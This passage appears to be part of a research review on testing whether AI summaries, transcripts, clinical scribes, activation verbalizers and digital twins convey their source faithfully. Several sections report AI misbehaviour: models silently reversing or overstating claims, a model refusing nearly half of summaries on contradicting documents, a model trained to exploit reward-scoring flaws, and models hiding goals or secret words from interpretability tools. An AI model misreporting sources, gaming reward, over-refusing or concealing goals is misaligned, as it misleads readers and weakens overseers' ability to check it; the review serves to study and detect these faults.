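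Later systems did better on the AphasiaBank recordings that Whisper had failed on. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a system that produced no harmful inventions on them, though it got stuck repeating text on ten. Sonix, a company that sells transcription, reports that five other services invented nothing comparable on 187 of these samples. But Koenecke and colleagues chose those samples because Whisper failed on them, so another system could invent sentences as often as Whisper on other recordings and still do much better on these.

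Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version in 2026, eight times as many as its nearest open competitor. He tested several versions of Whisper on 42 recordings of an empty room and on recordings in which someone actually says a phrase that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching".

| Version | Wrote words for an empty room | Transcribed the phrase when someone said it |
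|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| A Malay version trained partly on audio without speech | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malay version had learned to write nothing when no one spoke, but it also deleted real speech. A test that used only recordings of empty rooms would have shown a great improvement, and would have given a perfect score to software that never wrote anything. Zolkepli's version was trained on recordings with and without speech, so it could not succeed just by avoiding certain phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a more varied set of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.

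Checking a transcript without its source works badly. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hallucinations, or made-up text, in Whisper's transcripts. It measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that were correct. The best score was 58.7% when the models had the correct transcript and 32.8% when they had only Whisper's text.

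### Ways of comparing a summary with its source

Because summaries are meant to reword their source and leave things out, checkers compare claims rather than count wrong words. For example, a tenant might write to the council: "The lift has been broken since March, and I can't carry my son's wheelchair down from the fourth floor." An AI model might summarise this as "A fourth-floor tenant reports that the lift broke in May."

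A human annotator would split the summary into separate claims and look for each in the letter. They would find that the tenant lives on the fourth floor and the lift is broken, but that the summary has the wrong month.

An *entailment* check automates this by estimating the probability that the source implies a given sentence. The researchers behind *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one on 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials. They paired each sentence of a summary with the trial record and calculated:

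faithfulness = sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5 ÷ all sentences scored

A *question-answering* check generates questions from the summary, such as "When did the lift break?", and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the letter. The differing answers, "May" and "March", would expose the error here. A *model judge*, the most flexible option, is a language model given both texts and instructions for rating the summary.

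Claim-by-claim annotation, entailment checks and question-answering checks, as described here, all start from the summary, so they would not detect that it leaves out the wheelchair, which is probably the reason the tenant wrote. A model judge could detect this if instructed to look for omissions. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the letter, list its points and look for each one in the summary. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) separates the qualities that these two directions test, faithfulness and coverage, and finds that measures of one do not capture the other.

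Human checkers also err predictably when they give one verdict on a whole summary. A single unsupported sentence should fail it, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that people often pass a summary that is mostly right. They had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had passed or failed. In two collections, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence scores than to the lowest score with all five models. In the other two, this was true with three of the five. The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed, and found that the source failed to support 61 of them.

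Developers often rank automatic checkers by how closely they match such human verdicts, so a checker that misses isolated errors could rank above one that catches them.

### How far model judges agree with people

The best judge in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst disagreed on as many as 29%. Errors at even the lowest of these rates add up over a long text. A judge that wrongly rejects one in ten supported sentences, at random, will reject at least one sentence in 65% of error-free ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

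*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two model judges with experts on 320 summaries. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judges' agreement with the experts was 0.64 and 0.53 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency, which is worse than chance. The low fluency results may be partly because the judges were instructed to look for formatting problems and the summaries were entirely in lower case.

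Language models agree even less with human raters on whether a summary fairly represents a person's opinion. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), standard language models rated summaries of public opinion on how well they represented a given person's view and on how informative, neutral and useful for policy they were. The correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings never exceeded 0.4.

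Judges do much better with a narrow question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check only whether a summary reported one particular claim as the source had stated it. The judge agreed with people almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance).

Low agreement can also mean that people disagree with each other. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, and found low agreement among them, with an alpha of about 0.25. On that question, a model judge matched the group's average answers more closely than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

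The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested whether leading models could check claims against the scientific papers behind them, and found that the models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported. This leniency is a particular problem for science summaries, because overstatement is one of their most common faults. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which examines AI-written hotel highlights, also found language models unreliable as judges of faithfulness. It found that entailment checks and simple statistical measures worked better, agreeing moderately with people.

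### Science summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, relied on human coders. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Two experts marked a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of these things:

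- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One abstract, for instance, reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the AI summaries as in the originals. The difference was larger for some of the newer models. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

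| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make a model more likely to produce them, much as telling someone not to think of an elephant makes them think of one.

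They also compared summaries of the full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Summaries written by experts for other doctors are a high standard for comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

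A change of tense is weak evidence that a summary is misleading, because the present tense is an ordinary way to report a well-supported finding, as in "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks." Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far the summaries departed from what the scientists wrote, but did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research findings in a broad, past-tense or hedged form. Laypeople judged the broad versions more credible, and applicable to more people, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A scientist who checks an AI summary of her own work might therefore approve a sentence that lay readers will interpret more broadly than she does. The chatbots wrote no summaries in this study, so it cannot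 show whether they overgeneralise less than the 2025 models did.

Belem and colleagues tested 2026 models for a related fault, changing how certain a claim sounds. They asked the models to rewrite single sentences, and their judge decided whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. When rewriting scientific findings for a newspaper, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the apparent certainty 56% of the time, GPT-5.4 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70%. Journalists changed it 24% of the time in their news reports, though they may have had other information to go on. Most of the models raised the apparent certainty of findings more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, raising it in 15% of its news rewrites and lowering it in about 31%.

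In another task, the models repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. A patient's scan results could go through several rewrites if one AI model drafts the report, another summarises it and a third explains it to the patient.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty cut the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%, averaged over five models. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so a tester who looked only at the average shift would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

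The two research teams disagree about whether it helps to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common.

### Whether minority opinions survive

A government that consults thousands of people may read only a summary of their answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Standard model judges agreed poorly with people, so the researchers trained their own judge on human ratings. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48.

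For each of two questions, the researchers gathered another 1,000 opinions and asked contributors whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The trained judge then scored how well the summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Groups picked at random differed by no more than 0.002, so chance does not explain the gaps.

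People can be wrong about being in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one crediting tariffs with restarting conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the others. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either group were in both.

The average gaps look small but could include serious losses. A difference of 0.08 could mean that every minority opinion was conveyed slightly less clearly, or that 8% of them were left out while the others were conveyed perfectly. The scores also depend on a judge whose ratings match people's only moderately well. Many people who felt they were in a minority wrote hesitantly, and a vague opinion may be harder for the judge to match with anything in a summary.

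The study does not show whether contributors recognise their own views in the summaries. Before rating the summaries, the 4,500 raters wrote down their own opinions, which gave them something specific to look for. But the models never received those opinions, so a rater with a common view could feel represented by what somebody else had said.

To test whether contributors recognize their points in a summary, researchers could show each contributor two summaries in random order, one made with her comment and one without it, and ask which includes her point. If she can't tell, the point may be in both summaries because other people made it too. If nobody else made it, the summary made with her comment left it out.

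Summaries may be especially likely to leave out personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that people and language models wrote on proposed US regulations. Claims from experience made up 5.8% of the people's claims and 0.8% of the models'. The models were writing comments, not summarising them, but a tester could check whether summaries also leave out experiences like the tenant's struggle with the wheelchair.

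### What AI scribes leave out

AI scribes that write clinical notes have to do more than transcribe. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that somebody has to judge what is clinically relevant and what the record can safely omit. Leaving a sentence out may therefore be a good decision or a dangerous mistake.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares six products for primary care. All six omitted or deleted something at least once, and three generalised something specific. The comparison records only whether each type of error occurred, so a product that left out one word counts the same as one that regularly lost symptoms.

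Inventions seem to be rarer, but published rates are hard to interpret. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, mentions studies with rates of about 1% to 3%, and notes that some researchers count only false statements while others include omissions. For medical summaries more generally, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a more careful scheme, used in a pilot where physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes. They recorded omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias separately, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. The "accidental inclusions" category is useful because a scribe can record something the patient really said but that doesn't belong in a medical record, such as a joke about the car park.

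Who does the checking also affects the result. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes and found both inventions and omissions infrequent. The same paper cites other studies in which omissions were the most common error. A doctor reading her note will probably notice a symptom the patient never mentioned, but she has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. Self-audits therefore probably undercount omissions. Scripted visits, like those Rabotin and colleagues staged, avoid this problem because the tester knows in advance everything the note should contain.

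### When every sentence is true

A summary can pass checks for both faithfulness and coverage and still give the wrong impression. For example, a shopkeeper might write to a consultation, "I like the idea of a bus lane. But if lorries can't stop outside, I'll lose my shop." The summary might read, "A shopkeeper likes the idea of a bus lane. She also raised a point about lorry access." Both sentences are true and both of her topics appear, but a councillor would probably count her as a supporter.

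The comparison doesn't show how much each point mattered to the shopkeeper, but she can tell the tester. Before she sees the summary, the tester could ask her to divide 100 points among the things she wanted to get across. She might give 10 to liking the idea and 90 to losing the shop. People who have read only the summary then divide 100 points by what they think matters to her. If they give 70 to liking the idea and 30 to losing the shop, the summary has shifted 60 points from her main concern to a polite opening remark.

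The order of these steps matters because someone who reads the summary first may adjust her account to fit it, just as the writers with slanted assistants misremembered their earlier opinions.

Asking the speaker also helps when the source is misleading. A patient may say "left knee" while pointing to the right one. An AI scribe that works only from sound will write "left", and its note will match the recording.

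Written sources can mislead too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly research papers stated their main result in different sections. Except in the social sciences and humanities, papers generally stated it more strongly in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. A faithful summary of an abstract could therefore claim more than the scientists did in their discussion, and only they could say which version they stand by.

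### Changing one fact in the source

Most tests of summaries use ordinary documents, whose contents a language model could often guess, so a correct statement in the summary may come from the document or from the model's prior expectations. A tester can find out which by changing one fact in the document and checking whether the summary changes to match.

Zahraei and colleagues did this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template and presented their claim as the conclusion of a large study, but the claim in one conflicted with the claim in the other. One version agreed with what language models generally treat as true, and the other contradicted it. The researchers calculated the difference between two rates:

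gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of contradicting documents (%)

A model that faithfully reported every document would have a gap of zero. When simply asked for a summary, all 22 models and training versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, with summaries that were faithful to 99.0% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the contradicting ones. A tester who used only the agreeing documents would have concluded that it almost never misreports a source.

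Models failed in different ways. On health, science and social topics where safety training is strongest, one version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, reported the opposite of what the contradicting document said 46.9% of the time, without disclosing the change. The rate was 6.2% before the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the same topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time but refused to write the summary 46.6% of the time. A refusal also fails to convey the message, but the reader can tell that something is missing.

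There are good reasons for a model not to repeat a dangerous falsehood without comment, so Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim and then adds a separate disclaimer. They object only to silent changes, which mislead the reader about what the document says.

The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked only for a summary, the models misreported between 37% and 46% of the posts, but nearly always by making the claim sound less certain. They reversed a claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses, some of which they wrote after reasoning step by step. The claims in the posts were less forceful than those in the artificial documents, and the models' changes were milder too.

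The gap was close to zero for moral, political and unsettled scientific questions, on which the models had no confident belief. This is encouraging for people who want a model to pass on an opinion, but less so for anyone whose true account the model would judge false, such as a patient with an unlikely symptom.

Telling a model to be faithful helped in most cases but made five of 15 models worse. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, so the model could no longer do this, and its faithfulness on one group of topics fell by 26 points. Retraining worked better. When the researchers rebuilt one model's training examples to make faithful summaries the preferred answers, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

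A tester can use the same method on an ordinary message. In the shopkeeper's letter, she could change "I'll lose my shop" to "I'll lose a little trade", then have the model summarise each version several times, because it may word its summary differently each time. Someone who doesn't know which version produced which summary then tries to match them. If that person does no better than chance, the summaries give no useful information about how much the shopkeeper stands to lose. If the matches are correct, the tester still has to read the summaries for errors, since a summary can reflect the change but describe it wrongly.

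The edit has to leave the letter coherent. If the tester moved the tenant to the ground floor but left her carrying a wheelchair downstairs, a model might reasonably ignore the new floor. The edit should also concern a fact that a good summary would include, which the tester can identify from the points the shopkeeper assigned at the start.

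## Does a language model report more than it could have guessed?

An assistant that has a tenant's address, age and last three complaints can write a believable fourth one before she says anything. If it correctly reports that her lift is broken, she may have told it so, or it may have guessed, since lifts in old buildings often break. A tester can tell these apart only by measuring how accurate the assistant is without her input. Brain decoders have to beat the same kind of baseline, but language models guess so well from context that their baseline is much harder to beat.

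### One model describing another

Researchers can make this comparison most strictly when the principal is another language model, because they can control what it learns. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. In *activation verbalization*, researchers copy activations from a target model into a second model, the verbalizer, which describes them in words. They hope to learn what the target's inputs and outputs don't show, such as a goal it has learned to hide. The target is the principal, its activations are the signal, and the verbalizer is a mediator with a strong prior of its own.

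In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token into a copy of the target and lets the copy complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole text into a copy trained to answer questions about activations. Earlier studies had judged both methods with simple questions, such as asking for the currency of a country the target had just read about. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a model that received the original text but no activations. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

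| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| The country a food comes from | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| The company that makes a product | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| The constellation a star belongs to | 41% | 28% | 43% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% |

With a second model, Ministral, text alone scored 68%, ahead of LIT at 61% and Patchscopes at 27%. LIT did significantly better than text alone on the two questions about athletes, but the scoring may explain that, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens and the text-only model tended to be wordy.

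LIT may still have used the activations, but these questions couldn't show whether it had, because anyone who knows that Japan uses the yen can answer them without the activations.

Activations also contain traces of the text that produced them, so a verbalizer could recover the text and answer from that, a shortcut called *text inversion*. To test how well this shortcut works, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This method averaged 64%, the same as LIT.

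### Facts that only the target had learned

A better test needs information that the target has and the verbalizer lacks, as in the message-passing tests of facilitated communication. Li and colleagues invented people and wrote biographies and interviews that gave each one a country, a sport, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. They trained only the target on these texts, then gave the verbalizer the target's activations and asked it about each person.

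They made three versions. In the first, the details suited the names, so someone with a Japanese name might well come from Japan. In the second, they shuffled the details among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the details. The table averages the scores over the six questions.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details suit the name | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
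| Shuffled details | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of LIT's success disappeared when the answer could no longer be guessed from a name. Patchscopes kept some of its score on sports and board games, but it gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer. There are few enough sports that at least one of those attempts will often be right by luck.

The shuffled version also works like a different-cue trial, because the target had learned one set of details while the verbalizer's general knowledge suggested another, stereotypical set. Li and colleagues checked the verbalizer's answers against both sets and found that they fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

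They also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, since the target hadn't been taught the facts. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the made-up words can only have come from the verbalizer's own training.

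The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. The target could answer questions about the made-up people when asked directly, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite food every time it reads their name. If the fact was missing from the activations, no verbalizer could have found it.

Verbalizers also did badly on activations from an unrelated model. When Ministral read Llama's activations with LIT, it scored 0% on currencies, compared with 78% to 79% when Llama read its own. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise finds that models explain a target model better the more their activations resemble the target's. A similar model may read the activations better, but it has probably also learned the same facts and makes the same guesses.

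### Replies from the developers

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. They then rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. A verbalizer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the extra kinds of training made no clear difference for that model.

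These scores are low, but they suggest that some of what the target learned got through. The activations may not have contained much more. Karvonen and colleagues found that their targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of them.

They got clearer results with 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. The oracle started as a copy of the original model and had not been trained on the secret words. It named the right word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. They acknowledge that the oracle often guesses and doesn't indicate when it is unsure.

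*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out the possibility that the text gave the word away. It gave identical text to three models with different secret words, and one verbalizer, which had never seen any of the three, produced three different answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) applies the same control to replies by forcing every model to give the same neutral one.

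An oracle failed a test of this kind when the differences were subtler. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written while solving maths problems. Each phrase could occur both when the problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary measurement. The oracle received activations from each phrase in both situations and gave the same answer for both with 53 of the 54 phrases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and 59% of the time it reported missing information when there was none.

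The two results are compatible. A secret word trained into a model may be active whatever the input, while a missing measurement may leave little trace in a phrase like "No, because it's a".

Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could reveal facts that Chinese models had learned but would not discuss, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. They also ran the oracle without activations, and on some prompts it revealed more than it did with them. The oracle came from the same model family and had learned the same history, and its training as an oracle had apparently weakened its own censorship. Anyone who saw only the results with activations would have thought the oracle was getting these facts from the target.

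But the activations clearly helped in one case. The researchers shifted a model's activations toward "pirate", so slightly that its writing barely changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model reading the text did not.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of the poor results came from the scoring. Their oracles tended to answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet it generally gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true case above a random false one, was 0.83.

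That is a good reason to look at probabilities as well as answers, but it may not explain Jakkli and colleagues' result on flattery. They had already reported an AUC, which was only 0.60. A bias towards "no" would lower it only if they had calculated it from yes/no answers alone.

Bauer and colleagues also showed that asking the same question repeatedly can catch some of the guesses. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only words that at least eight answers agreed on, they had an answer for 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Repetition works here because wrong guesses vary, so it wouldn't catch a verbalizer that makes the same stereotyped guess every time.

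### Descriptions that have to rebuild the signal

A question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle can say yes because the question makes it plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no question. Their verbalizer writes a free description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a closer match, which they measure as:

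share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the result is no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 means it is a perfect copy. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't check whether the description is true, even though it looks like a direct measure of how much information the description conveys. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors, not claims. A description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty could still help the reconstructor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find descriptions with the right theme but false details. They also acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

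Their most impressive test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents investigating the model more often worked out the cause of its behavior when they could read the verbalizer's descriptions, which sometimes named the study.

However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. An investigator who only wants to find out what the model learned in training may not care which copy reveals it. But as a test of reading activations, the experiment has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified, which is that the verbalizer already had the answer.

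### Could someone have guessed the explanation?

Secrets that researchers train into a model are convenient for testing, but investigators usually want to explain ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on mistakes and oddities that models produce on their own. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9. The actual range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

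The researchers collected many such experiments and had an AI agent predict their results. The agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and all of these changes could have been due to chance.

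The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit changed, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. Several of the researchers had helped develop the oracles or the autoencoders, so they are less likely to have tested them carelessly.

They then re-examined four explanations that the autoencoder paper had presented as discoveries. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For all four cases and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in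 at least six of ten attempts.

They wrote those descriptions knowing the causes, which may have made the guesses easier. And someone with three plausible explanations still has to choose between them. A tool could help with that choice, but the prediction test measured much the same skill, and the tools added nothing there.

Asking a model about itself may not do better. Researchers trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to make these predictions about the other, using the same evidence. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had inside information about itself.

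The baseline also depends on who is guessing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It nearly always did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. So Qwen had picked up information it didn't report when asked, but the descriptions may add little for someone who can give the text to Opus.

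*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that someone reading activations can outperform someone reading the text only on information that is missing from the text. The results with Qwen show that this holds only if the person reading the text can extract everything in it. The fairest way to measure what a principal contributes to an assistant's message is therefore to compare that message with one the same assistant writes from the same context, without anything from the principal. Using a weaker model for the comparison would make the principal's contribution look larger than it is.

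### Agents that answer for a person

A *digital twin* is a language model given enough information about a person to answer as that person would. Start-ups already sell twins for market research, and supporters imagine them negotiating or dating on someone's behalf. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The researchers asked each twin the questions from these studies and compared its answers with the person's, across 1,784 people and 164 outcomes.

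They measured accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too. For comparison, they gave the same model either no information about the person or only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion.

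| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' accuracy of about 75% was only 0.119 higher than that of random answers (last row). A model given no information about the person achieved 0.105 of that improvement, or 88%. Demographic facts added 0.012, and the hundreds of other answers added 0.002, which could easily be chance.

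The correlations are more encouraging, since they rise with each addition. But a correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for demographics alone.

Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues show this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off. That would be good enough for a researcher who wants to know which people feel less in control, but less good for the person whose answer of 2 was reported as a 3.

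The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closest to those of the demographic model, next closest to those of a model with no personal information, and furthest from those of the person it represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Correlations were lower on political questions and wherever one answer was more socially acceptable, so the twins' answers reflected differences between people less well on some of the subjects where speaking for people matters most.

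Changing the model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Newer models might do better. The 500 answers may also have contained little relevant to the new questions, in which case even a perfect mediator would have had to guess.

### When agreement comes from easy questions

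Earlier studies of twins seemed more successful. According to Peng and colleagues, one built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy on a well-known social survey. Another, which produced the twins that Peng and colleagues used, reported 88%. Both studies divided the twins' accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers. Before this adjustment, the twins in the second study were 72% accurate on the same distance measure that Peng and colleagues used, which implies that people were about 82% consistent with themselves.

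Dividing by consistency is fair, because a twin cannot be expected to match a person's answers better than the person can repeat them. But it corrects only the top of the scale. The bottom should be the score of a model without personal information, and the second study did not compare its twins even with a demographic model.

The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but it calculated this across questions for each person. If nearly everyone approves of helping a neighbour and disapproves of littering, a twin that gives the usual answers will correlate well with almost anybody. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so giving the usual answer for everyone does not raise it.

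A small example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose a housing association asks its residents ten yes/no questions. On six of them, 95% of residents give the same answer, and on the other four they split evenly. Three kinds of agent then answer on each resident's behalf.

| Agent | Six easy questions | Four divided questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the most common answer | 95% | 50% | 77% |
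| Has the resident's age and income | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Has interviewed the resident | 95% | 70% | 85% |

Over all ten questions, the interview seems to add only 6 points to what age and income reveal, but on the four divided questions it adds 15. The overall scores also depend on how many easy questions the questionnaire's writer included. With nine easy questions and one divided one, an agent that always gave the most common answer would score 90.5% and appear to beat the agent that had done the interviews.

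The tester should choose the divided questions from the whole group's answers, before looking at any one resident's. If she kept only the questions where a particular resident disagreed with the majority, the common-answer agent would always score zero, and an agent that always contradicted the majority would score 100%.

Scoring only divided questions has a drawback too, because it leaves out the 5% of residents who disagree with nearly everyone, and an average answer misrepresents them most. The tester can report a separate figure for them, along with how often the agent wrongly attributes an unusual view to someone who holds a common one.

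### When the agent votes or bargains

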